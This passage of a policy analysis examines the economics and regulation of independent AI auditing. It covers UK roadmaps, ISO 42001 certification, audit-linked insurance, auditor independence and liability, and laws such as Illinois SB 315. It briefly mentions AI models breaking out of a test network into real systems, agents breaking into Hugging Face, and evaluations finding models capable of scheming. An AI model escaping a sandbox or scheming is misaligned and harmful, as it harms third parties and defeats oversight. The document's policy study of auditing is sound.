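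When people repeat the forecasts, the conditions attached to them tend to change. In his foreword to the 2024 report, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although Frontier's estimate doesn't depend on new action. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, puts the market's potential at nearly £19 billion "if the right conditions are created", which a reader could easily take to mean the right conditions for assurance companies.

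### How much of it is independent auditing?

The roadmap describes third-party firms as "a relatively small portion" of the British market but doesn't give a number, so the narrowest figure for the industry is the 84 specialists and their £0.36 billion. This is still too broad a count of auditors, because specialists sell tools and advice as well as audits. Most specialists are small or medium-sized, and many have fewer than ten employees. DSIT cites research by British regulators which found that larger providers tend to audit a system's full lifecycle, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off audits of governance.

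The count depends heavily on the definition, as a neighbouring market shows. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, a study for the government, found 66 companies in the UK that protect AI systems from attack. Only 14 did nothing else, and specialist providers had a median of 16 UK staff. Auditing a frontier developer requires some of the same skills and several others, such as biosecurity, so probably fewer than 14 companies could lead such an audit.

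The total includes software sales, so it could double without the addition of a single frontier auditor. A legislature assessing whether it could enforce an audit requirement would learn more from a list of qualified lead auditors and the number of months each had free.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader estimate, based on modelling, that the world market for AI assurance technologies will reach $276 billion by 2030. This category consists of products, and the estimate is several times the British forecast for 2035.

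### The 2025 roadmap

DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. It lists four barriers: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. The first two make each other worse. Buyers can't tell which providers are good, and providers can't easily find or train staff because nobody has agreed what an AI auditor should know. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, found that providers train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

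Sharing information is difficult for both assurance providers and their clients. A provider may need training data, the model's parameters or records of how the company manages changes. The client may refuse for commercial reasons, or hand over more than the job requires and create a security risk. One technical solution is a secure environment in which an evaluator can run tests without being able to copy the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The roadmap acknowledges that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak.

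To improve quality, the government considered three schemes.

| Scheme | What it checks | Possible benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | Buyers can see who has qualified; newcomers get a career path | It needs courses and exams that barely exist, and the profession overlaps with cybersecurity and data science |
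| Process certification | A method, such as a way of auditing for bias | Different providers do the same job consistently | Standards are new, many services are bespoke, and methods keep changing |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Customers get a mark of credibility that other countries may recognise | Few standards exist for an accredited firm to work to |

The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for process certification or accreditation. It worried that process certification would be expensive and might imply agreement on methods where there wasn't any. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms in a 2021 survey had opted out because of the expense. An AI assurance method could be out of date by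 the time it was certified. Accreditation had begun on a small scale, with a UKAS pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems.

Starting by certifying individuals is sensible because general skills go out of date more slowly than test methods. It also means the government doesn't have to decide what a good audit looks like for every kind of AI system. The roadmap suggests auditing as the first specialism to certify because it is more mature than the rest of the field. But the government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body even for auditing, and preferred to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of skills.

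Certifying auditors would only partly solve the problem of hidden quality. A qualified auditor can still do a superficial job if her employer has agreed a low price or the client withholds documents. Certification also wouldn't make a company commission an audit it doesn't want.

### What had happened by autumn 2026

The roadmap promised a consortium to build the profession, a skills framework, a map of the information that auditors need, and an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The AI Assurance Consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional institute for computing, chairs it, and techUK leads a group that represents industry. The consortium has to produce a code of ethics, the skills framework and the information map in its first year. All three were still in progress in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). Professional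 certification will follow, so Britain will probably not have certified AI auditors under this scheme before the second half of 2027.

The roadmap had said the fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026. Instead, in January the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement in government-backed AI assurance drive*, describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund. NPL received the contract without having to compete for it, according to *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a notice on the government's procurement site, Find Tender. The contract runs for an estimated four years from April 2026.

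If the £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million, about £500,000 remains for everyone else, though the government may have added money. techUK's programme for a meeting on 28 September 2026 still included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so an assurance start-up that had planned around a spring competition was still waiting in the autumn.

The centre could still be valuable. Its contract covers research on evaluating AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and help for companies that develop and validate assurance products. If two evaluators test the same safeguards and report failure rates of 2% and 9%, a regulator may not currently be able to tell whether one team was more skilled or the two counted failures differently. Common measures would help explain the difference. But the contract averages about £2.6 million a year and funds better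 methods rather than audits, which companies still have to pay for themselves.

### Support in the United States, matchmaking in Singapore

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications and internet policy, had looked at the same shortage in March 2024. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports that organisations responding to a consultation described too few qualified people, too little funding, incomplete standards, and poor access to data and computing power. Anthropic told the agency that people skilled in red-teaming worked inside private AI labs. An independent auditor would therefore have to recruit from the companies it wanted to examine, and match their pay.

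The responses also raised a problem with demand. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argued that developers may avoid rigorous auditors and prefer more superficial ones. If so, training more good auditors would not fix the problem, because they could still lose business to less rigorous competitors.

The NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, including money for education and research, prize competitions, datasets, computing power, and help for auditors in getting access to systems. It also wanted the government to be able to evaluate AI systems itself, in case private auditors did poor work. This second proposal goes further than the British roadmap, because a government with its own testers can check an auditor's findings and is less dependent on two or three private firms.

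The NTIA did not say what the government should do first, calling this an urgent question for policymakers. The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their work isn't evidence that it took the NTIA's advice on private auditors, because the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, already existed when the NTIA made its recommendation.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot pairs companies that test AI with organisations deploying generative AI applications, and aims to turn their experience into common testing practices. A small testing firm gets a real system to work on and a reference for its next sale, and the deployer learns what testing involves before it chooses a supplier on the open market.

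The pilot develops supply and demand together, which suits a market where buyers don't know what they are buying better than a training programme alone would. The number of pairs of testers and deployers matters less than how many deployers pay for a second round of testing without an organiser. The pilot covers applications, such as a hospital's system for summarising records, so testers can learn a lot about how AI fails in practice, but they don't get to see inside the company that trained the underlying model.

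### Would more auditors bring more customers?

In 2024 DSIT planned to raise demand as well as supply. It proposed an online platform where companies could find assurance services, and a free self-assessment tool that it hoped to build into government procurement. Frontier Economics had listed incentives for companies to use assurance among its five areas for policy. None of the four main actions in the 2025 roadmap was an incentive or a requirement to buy assurance.

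A reasonable argument for working on supply first is that buyers may hold back because they can't identify a competent provider. Certification would then bring in customers as well as improve the service. DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders offers some support. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations, and many gave a poor understanding of assurance as a reason. Companies are also unlikely to buy services they have never heard of, and just 35% of respondents were familiar with red-teaming, compared with 94% for compliance audits.

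Karner and colleagues provide a better test because they interviewed people on both sides of one market. Between August and October 2025, they spoke to government representatives and suppliers in British defence and security in 15 interviews. Several interviewees called third parties "critical" to defence, which lacks the skills and facilities to do all the work itself. Police forces had the NPL test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the NPL subcontracted a private company.

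The security agencies adopted AI early, when hardly any assurance firms existed, so they built their own teams. Outside firms have since appeared, but the agencies still do most of the work in-house and buy tools only for specialised tasks. An in-house team needs no fresh security vetting, and one interviewee described existing internal processes as "free resources".

Suppliers, for their part, complained that contracts were short and that they couldn't tell whether a pilot project would lead to anything larger. A firm with a six-month pilot has little reason to spend two years training a machine-learning engineer as an auditor, so steady orders would do more for the supply of auditors here than another course would. Public sector interviewees also thought that many providers concentrated on frontier AI when defence needed checks on a wider range of systems.

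The same logic applies to frontier audits, although defence is an unusual market, with secret data and slow procurement, and 15 interviews are a small sample. In the earlier example, an audit cost $1 million and was worth $400,000 to the developer. Training more auditors would have to cut the price by 60% before the developer bought one voluntarily. Certification might make a good audit worth more to customers, perhaps $600,000, but the developer still wouldn't buy one for $1 million.

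Better supply can probably enlarge the industry the government counts, especially where companies already want help and can't find it. It seems much less likely to produce regular, deep audits of frontier developers, because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying for them. In 2024 the Social Market Foundation proposed that ministers draw up a three-year plan for introducing mandatory assurance standards, which would have given firms a reason to hire before the requirement took effect.

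### Why Britain has not required audits

The roadmap gives no direct reason for leaving audits voluntary. In 2024 DSIT said the government intended to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI, alongside proportionate, pro-innovation regulation by sector. It also wanted to support third-party assurance without being "overly burdensome or restricting the growth of the market".

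The roadmap's case against moving quickly to regulated professional standards and certified processes suggests further reasons: technical standards are unfinished, the quality of providers is unclear, and best practice is still changing. If the law required every company to buy an audit now, much of the money would go to firms whose competence nobody had checked, and the audits might give false reassurance.

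This argument is strong against a broad mandate but weaker against a narrow requirement for frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own published safety policy without waiting for an international standard on AI testing. The requirement would apply to a handful of companies that can easily afford it. Competent auditors would still be scarce, but a firm date in law would give them a reason to expand, which a voluntary code of ethics does not.

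## Can auditors earn a living where no law requires an audit?

Some auditors can already earn a living without a legal requirement, because companies that sell AI products pay outsiders to certify how they manage AI and to test products such as customer-service agents. A firm that audited only frontier developers would find it much harder, because it would have few possible customers and expensive staff, and could be sued for far more than it earns in fees.

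Leicht similarly argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that assurance against a narrow range of risks survives on ordinary market demand, while safety evaluations of new models need grants and state contracts. He wrote this around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, before Anthropic committed at least $1 billion to evaluation capacity in 2026. That commitment seems to count against his argument, but it is one developer's choice, and an auditor can only build a business on voluntary demand if it can replace a client that leaves.

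### Business customers mostly want a certificate

A company that buys an AI tool wants to know whether it will leak data, give customers false answers or break down. Its procurement department also wants documentation for its records. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists vendors under pressure from customers and procurement teams among the likely buyers of certification for AI agents. The vendor usually pays for the check and shows the result to every customer who asks, so one certificate can help with many sales.

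The best evidence that vendors pay is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, became the first major cloud provider to announce accredited certification, which covered four of its AI services. A year later it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. Surveillance audits are follow-up checks that the management system still works.

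Individual certifiers may still have few clients in a given country. SGS (2025), a large testing and certification company, issued its first 42001 certificate in Japan in September 2025, to Godot, a behaviour-analysis software company. In January 2026 its competitor TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its own second certificate there, to the technology company Uniadex.

A worldwide total is harder to establish. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists certificates for 16 standards, and 42001 isn't one of them. Its absence doesn't mean that 42001 certificates were rare, since the list includes a standard with just 26. The survey counts 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and almost 1.5 million for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. If 42001 reached even a tenth of the information security figure, certifiers would have nearly 10,000 certificates between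 them. From 2025, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) compiles the survey from a global database of accredited certificates, which may make 42001 certificates easier to track.

A customer has to read the scope of a certificate to know what it covers. Uniadex's applies to a single internal chat application.

For many customers, evidence about how the vendor manages AI is enough. A bank choosing a chatbot can run its own tests, write penalties into the contract, and switch suppliers if the product performs poorly. It has much less reason to pay extra for evidence about whether the model could help someone build biological weapons, because it would bear only a tiny part of that harm. Customer demand can therefore support thousands of certificates without leading to any deep audits of the companies that train the underlying models.

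### Certifiers and accounting firms have entered

Certification appeals to auditors because it brings repeat business. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, sells 42001 certification in Switzerland (KPMG, 2026). It starts with a preliminary audit, then carries out the certification audit, in which auditors examine the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. Surveillance audits come in the second and third years. A certifier can therefore expect several years of work from each client and hire accordingly, and it can use much the same procedure for the next client.

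Established companies can also enter this market cheaply. BSI, the British Standards Institution, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by American, British and Dutch bodies. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) announces accreditation from Accredia, the Italian body. Both companies already had offices, sales staff and clients for other standards, so they can wait for demand to grow, while a start-up that sells only AI audits may run out of money first.

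Certifiers now also have rules to follow. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). An accreditation body can use it to check a certifier, which then uses 42001 to check a company. ISO says auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.

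Accreditation partly solves the problem that customers can't judge a certifier's quality, because an accreditation body can inspect the certifier's staff and methods. But it doesn't make certifiers capable of auditing frontier models, since a certifier could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42006 without employing anyone who knows how to elicit a model's hidden abilities.

Accounting firms have much of what a new profession needs, including experience collecting evidence, rules on independence and enough capital to survive a bad year. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for audits of frontier developers but does not plan to carry them out. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. He thinks existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could do the audits, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit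 institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). He imagines teams that combine an accounting firm's staff with security testers, specialists from AI safety non-profits and perhaps an academic.

So far, KPMG's certification work is better evidence of demand for audits of procedures than for Brundage's combined teams. An accounting firm can earn good money from ISO 42001 certification without hiring anyone from an AI safety non-profit, and will probably continue to until a client asks for more.

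### Insurance tied to an audit

An insurer wants to know how often a system will cause a loss and how large the loss will be. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has built a business around this question by combining a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, with audits and insurance. According to Fortune (2025), the price of the insurance reflects how safe the system is. A policy might cover an agent that reveals a customer's personal details or gives a wrong answer about tax.

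To certify an agent, AIUC tests it in thousands of hostile scenarios, and an outside audit firm collects evidence about the vendor's operations, legal arrangements and governance. Sensiba, one such firm, compares the evidence with the standard's requirements and sends its audit report to AIUC, which then issues the certificate. Schellman, another audit firm, says testing continues every quarter, so a certified vendor provides regular work.

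ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to buy insurance backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers voice agents that its customers deploy, and certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks on the system. Insurance gives the vendor a financial reason to do well on the test. But one customer is little evidence of how many others will follow or whether the premiums will cover the cost of the audits.

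AIUC wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The critic Zack Korman, cited in Zeltser's guide to the certification, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified unsafe agents, because they would have to pay the claims.

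The founders' reply is fairly strong for common, visible losses, since a company that insures bad agents will soon find out. But if AIUC passed most of the losses to other insurers and kept the certification fees, it would have less reason to be strict. The reply is also weaker for rare disasters, because an insurer might collect premiums for ten years before discovering that its tests had missed something.

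Insurers can also accept a fairly cheap check because an insurer covering a thousand similar agents needs to be right about them only on average, and automated simulations may be good enough for that. The insurer can also cap payouts or exclude harms it can't estimate. None of this works well for half a dozen frontier developers, where one very large claim could exceed all the premiums collected. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most plausible for the everyday risks of using AI, and less so for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Their caution is notable because two of the paper's contributors work at AIUC.

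It is also unclear whether ordinary insurance policies already cover AI-related harms. Some insurers want to exclude these harms, but governments often have to approve the exclusions first. A business that believes its general policy will pay has little reason to buy separate cover or the audit that comes with it.

### Governments and investors could buy more

A public body wants to know whether a particular system works for a particular job and whether it will survive scrutiny if something goes wrong. Some public bodies buy such checks, as British police forces did when they commissioned tests of facial recognition, but these covered only one application. A department buying a chatbot can ask a similarly narrow question, and tenders that reward a low price will discourage bidders from offering more evidence than the department demands.

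Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require a frontier audit before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. The government would specify the assurance level, the risks and the accreditation the auditor must hold. This could create paying customers without a law covering the whole industry. The requirement wouldn't reach developers that don't sell to governments, and they note that some, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize releasing products. But a large government customer has more power than most buyers, because its contract may be worth many times the price of an audit.

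Investors want to know whether a company has hidden problems that will reduce the value of their shares. Brundage told Kahn that it would make sense for them to demand independent audits, given the size of their investments. He also suggested that a listed developer without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or prosecution if an AI risk later hurt its share price. Kahn presents this demand from investors as a possibility and names no investor that has asked for an audit.

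Even a careful investor has limited financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a fund puts $500 million into a developer whose model later contributes to $100 billion of damage. The fund can lose its $500 million but normally owes the victims nothing. It will therefore pay for checks on fraud, data theft and faulty products before it pays for the assurance the public would want. Directors worried about lawsuits may also choose a modest audit, since they mainly need to show that they took reasonable care.

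### Developers buy short tests

Of all customers, frontier developers have the most to learn from an evaluation. They want to find serious flaws before release, and a named outside evaluator makes their system cards more convincing. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators as of January 2026, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent.

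The outside assessments these developers obtained rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and evaluators often had only days. A short test is cheap, doesn't delay a launch much and reveals few secrets. It may also provide most of the publicity value of a longer one.

Leicht points out that developers can benefit even from alarming results. A test that finds a model capable of sophisticated scheming is also evidence that the model is powerful, which suits a company that claims to be close to human-level AI. Such tests can still be useful, but because of this incentive a developer may be more willing to pay for evidence about what its model can do than for an audit of whether its managers ignored a warning.

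### How many clients does an independent auditor need?

Even if some frontier developers decided to buy regular audits, an auditor would still need enough clients to survive losing one. Financial auditing has long had numerical limits on an auditor's dependence on a single client. These limits are a useful comparison, though they don't bind AI auditors.

Under British rules, the total fees from a listed or other public-interest client should not regularly exceed 10% of an audit firm's annual income, or 15% for other clients, according to ICAEW. A firm that expects to exceed the limit regularly should refuse or give up the client. The 10% limit would be the closer comparison for a frontier developer that listed its shares.

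The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) is less strict. When a public-interest client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues an opinion. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign. For other clients, a firm must consider an outside review once the client's share has exceeded 30% for five years.

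If every client pays the same amount, a firm with *n* clients gets 1/*n* of its fees from each, so a 10% limit requires at least ten clients and a 15% limit requires at least seven.

| Clients paying equal fees | Share from each | Comparison with financial auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | Above every limit, including the international 30% |
| 6 | 17% | Above both British limits |
| 7 | 14% | Within the 15% limit |
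| 10 | 10% | Just within the 10% limit |

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. Brundage and colleagues include any developer whose systems are within a year of the state of the art. When discussing who works with outside assessors, they name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. These six are examples and exclude Chinese developers, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. An auditor that won all six as clients would get an average of 17% of its fees from each, which exceeds both British limits.

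A healthy market would not give one auditor every client. If two firms each audited three of the six developers, each client would provide a third of its auditor's income. Two firms that shared no clients would need 20 developers in total to meet a limit of 10% of income from any one client, or 14 to meet a 15% limit. Competition gives developers more choice, but in such a small market it also makes auditors more dependent on each client. Developers could reduce this dependence by dividing their work among several auditors, though each auditor could still have no more than six frontier clients.

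Unequal fees make the problem worse. If a firm has ten clients, nine might each buy a $1 million audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, while the tenth buys a deeper one, at AAL-3, for $4 million. The firm then earns $13 million, 31% of it from one developer. To keep that developer's share below 10%, the firm would need more than $40 million in revenue.

Clients that look separate may also have the same owner. According to ICAEW, the 2024 British standard requires firms to add together fees from companies controlled by the same person. Under a similar rule, an auditor couldn't reduce its dependence on a developer by working for the founder's other companies.

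One answer is a higher limit for AI, which Brundage and colleagues suggest may be necessary. Financial auditing has exceptions that could serve as models. A new British firm may exceed the 15% limit for up to two years if an outside reviewer checks its work. Under the international code, an auditor can stay beyond five years if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, for example because other suitable firms are scarce. These exceptions make sense when a firm is growing or a shortage is temporary. But there may never be ten frontier developers, so the exception could become permanent for AI auditors.

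### What the auditor has to pay for

Kahn's figures for AVERI give a rough idea of staff costs. AVERI planned to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI is a think tank, so this figure doesn't include the cost of carrying out audits.

At that rate, a $1 million audit pays for a little over two person-years of work. If each of the six developers bought one such audit a year, the market would be worth $6 million and support about 13 people. The estimate is crude, since developers might buy several audits a year or pay more than the minimum. Still, several competing firms probably could not each employ experts in biology, security, hardware and governance on that income.

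Kahn notes that developers also compete with auditors for scarce staff, often with lucrative offers. An auditor that raises salaries to keep its staff must charge more for work that developers are free not to buy, but one that doesn't may spend a year training someone who then leaves for the company she was auditing.

Much of an audit's cost is hard to predict. An evaluator may find a fault in the connection to a model only after hours of testing, or the developer may update the model halfway through and invalidate the earlier results. Under a fixed fee, the auditor pays for the repeated work and perhaps for the computing power. Developers also change their release dates, and the auditor has to pay its specialists while they wait.

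Handling confidential information adds to an auditor's costs. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material at the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This is cheaper than storing the material at the auditor's own office, but those staff can't easily work for another client on the same day, and colleagues elsewhere can't check all their evidence. An auditor that keeps sensitive material needs secure computers and premises, because thieves could attack it to get the developer's secrets.

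### Liability can exceed the fee

A firm that charges $1 million for an audit and earns a 15% profit makes $150,000. One successful claim for $30 million would wipe out the profit from 200 such audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where independent scrutiny would be most valuable.

Both clients and victims could sue an auditor. If an auditor reports a serious flaw and the developer's share price falls, the developer might sue even if the auditor acted in good faith. If the auditor misses the flaw, people harmed by it might argue that they relied on the auditor's opinion. A contract can limit the developer's claims, but generally not the claims of people who didn't sign it.

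Testing creates a more immediate danger. Suppose an evaluator builds an imitation computer network to test whether a model can break into it. A configuration mistake leaves a route to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company. This is quite realistic, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face. The victim of such an accident could blame the evaluator, the developer that supplied the model, or both. Even if the evaluator won in court, it would have legal bills, and other developers might hesitate to give it access to their models.

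A small firm may not survive a large claim, so victims may never receive the full amount. A large firm could pay but has more to lose, including its reputation with thousands of clients outside AI. It may decide that a frontier audit isn't worth the risk.

A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who meet certain conditions, could help auditors. Brundage and colleagues want it to protect good-faith work by auditors who follow established practices. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit was supposed to address. Without some protection, auditors will charge more, narrow their conclusions or avoid dangerous systems, but too much protection makes it safer to sell superficial audits.

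### Selling software or advice alongside audits

An auditor might depend less on a few developers by selling monitoring software to banks, training other companies' staff, or certifying management systems. If each client can provide at most 10% of an auditor's income, three frontier developers can provide at most 30%, and the other 70% has to come from elsewhere. With a 15% limit, at least 55% has to come from elsewhere.

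Selling to other customers can work well if they are unconnected with the developers, though managers may then put their best people on the larger business. It is unclear how much evaluators earn this way. Investors' support for Vals AI shows that they expect its sales to grow, not how much it earns now. ISMS.online, a seller of compliance software, cites a government estimate that up to 80% of British third-party assurance firms show "growth signals", but a firm can show these without making a profit.

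Selling other services to the developer under audit is more troubling. Suppose a firm with $20 million of revenue charges a developer $1 million for an audit and $3 million for monitoring software. The audit fee is only 5% of the firm's revenue, but the developer provides 20% in total and could withdraw all of it after a harsh report. The British limits therefore count all fees from a client, including those for other services.

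Advising developers creates another problem because the auditor may later have to judge its own work. If it helped design a developer's safeguards, it would be criticizing itself by reporting that they are weak. Separate teams reduce the conflict, but they still work for the same firm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want strict boundaries between assurance and consulting.

Financial auditors face a similar temptation to sell the audit cheaply to win more profitable work. IESBA's *Revised Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2022), a set of answers from the board's staff, explains that a firm may not lower its audit fee on the grounds that it can charge the same client much more for other services. The firm may, however, pass on savings from experience it gained through that other work. The board decided against a worldwide cap on the ratio of other fees to audit fees and relies partly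 on auditors' judgement.

A rule against pricing audits below cost would be valuable for AI. Without one, consulting companies could audit frontier models at a loss, make up the loss by helping developers sell those models, and drive out companies that only do evaluations. This would make audits cheaper for developers but leave the public relying on less independent auditors.

### When another company owns the auditor

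A successful evaluator has staff and tools that larger companies want. If an AI developer buys it, the evaluator stops being a third party for its new owner, and rival developers would be foolish to give it access to their unreleased models. The staff may keep doing excellent safety work inside the developer, but nobody outside it can hire them to do an audit.

An auditor owned by a security or consulting company can still test other companies' models, so the threat to its independence is less obvious. But the owner's other business can create conflicts of interest, as Accenture's work with Claude does for Faculty. A security company that sold protective software to developers would have a similar conflict when auditing them.

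Acquisitions have a large effect when few firms are qualified. Suppose three firms each audit two of six developers, and one developer buys one of the firms. The two remaining auditors now have three clients each and get a third of their income from each client, down from half. By the measure of fee dependence they have become more independent, but a developer that is unhappy with its auditor now has one alternative instead of two.

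## Which laws and agreements call for outside audits?

Only Illinois has passed a law that makes frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, and the requirement starts in 2028. The other measures in this table are voluntary, apply to narrower groups of AI systems, regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, or have not passed. The table is current as of early October 2026.

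| Instrument | Status | Who is covered | What is checked | Who may do the work | Who pays | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework; internal controls | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Developer | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
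| California SB 813 | Law | Auditors that want IVO status | The auditor's expertise and independence | IVOs that a state agency designates | Assessed company may pay | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of status |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Auditors that check compliance with state law | The auditor's registration and conduct | Registered auditors only | Auditors pay a registration fee | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry; referral for enforcement |
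| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Bill in the US House | "Large" frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | As in Illinois | Developer | One year after enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Same bill | "Very large" frontier developers | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Federally licensed IVOs | Developer hires the IVO | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
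| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The model's systemic risks | Qualified independent evaluators | Left open | Enforcement of the Act's duties from August 2026 | Fines under the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Law, postponed | Some biometric systems and regulated products | Conformity with the Act | Notified bodies | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
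| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six technology companies | Internal controls | An external auditor | Unsettled | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

### Illinois requires annual audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. California and New York have frontier safety laws too, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bill listed by the New York State Senate deals with third-party verification in that state.

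The Act requires each covered developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The developer must describe how it sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its models from theft and manages risks from internal use, and must then follow the framework. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework.

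The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a developer's framework is strict enough, so a developer with a weak one can still pass. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes the auditor's job as auditing compliance and assessing the internal controls behind it.

The competence rule is also fairly loose. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists from an evaluator. No state body licenses auditors, lists approved ones or has to agree to a developer's choice. The developer therefore decides who is competent, and the attorney general would have to challenge the choice afterwards. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier safety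 has few that an official could cite in such a dispute.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares in the developer would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a commercial partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic would. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, or expressly ban the auditor from also selling that developer consulting. The audit report must disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest, but such a conflict doesn't automatically disqualify the firm.

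An auditor can see all the materials she reasonably needs, though the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, which suggests they may sometimes obtain one, but it doesn't routinely entitle them to it. The lack of routine access is a serious weakness if the important findings are redacted.

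A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit could cost no more than buying one. Most developers will probably still comply, since a lawsuit from a state attorney general is bad publicity. The Act makes no exception for a developer that looks for an auditor and can't find one, but the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court might be lenient after an honest search.

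Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could hire its first auditor in late 2028 and publish the report in 2029. The Illinois law's requirement to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts that month will have almost no record of compliance to examine. Spreading the first audits over the year would make them more informative and put less strain on the small supply of auditors.

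### California regulates auditors without giving them clients

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply to be designated as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and proposed methods, and the agency will consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also have procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

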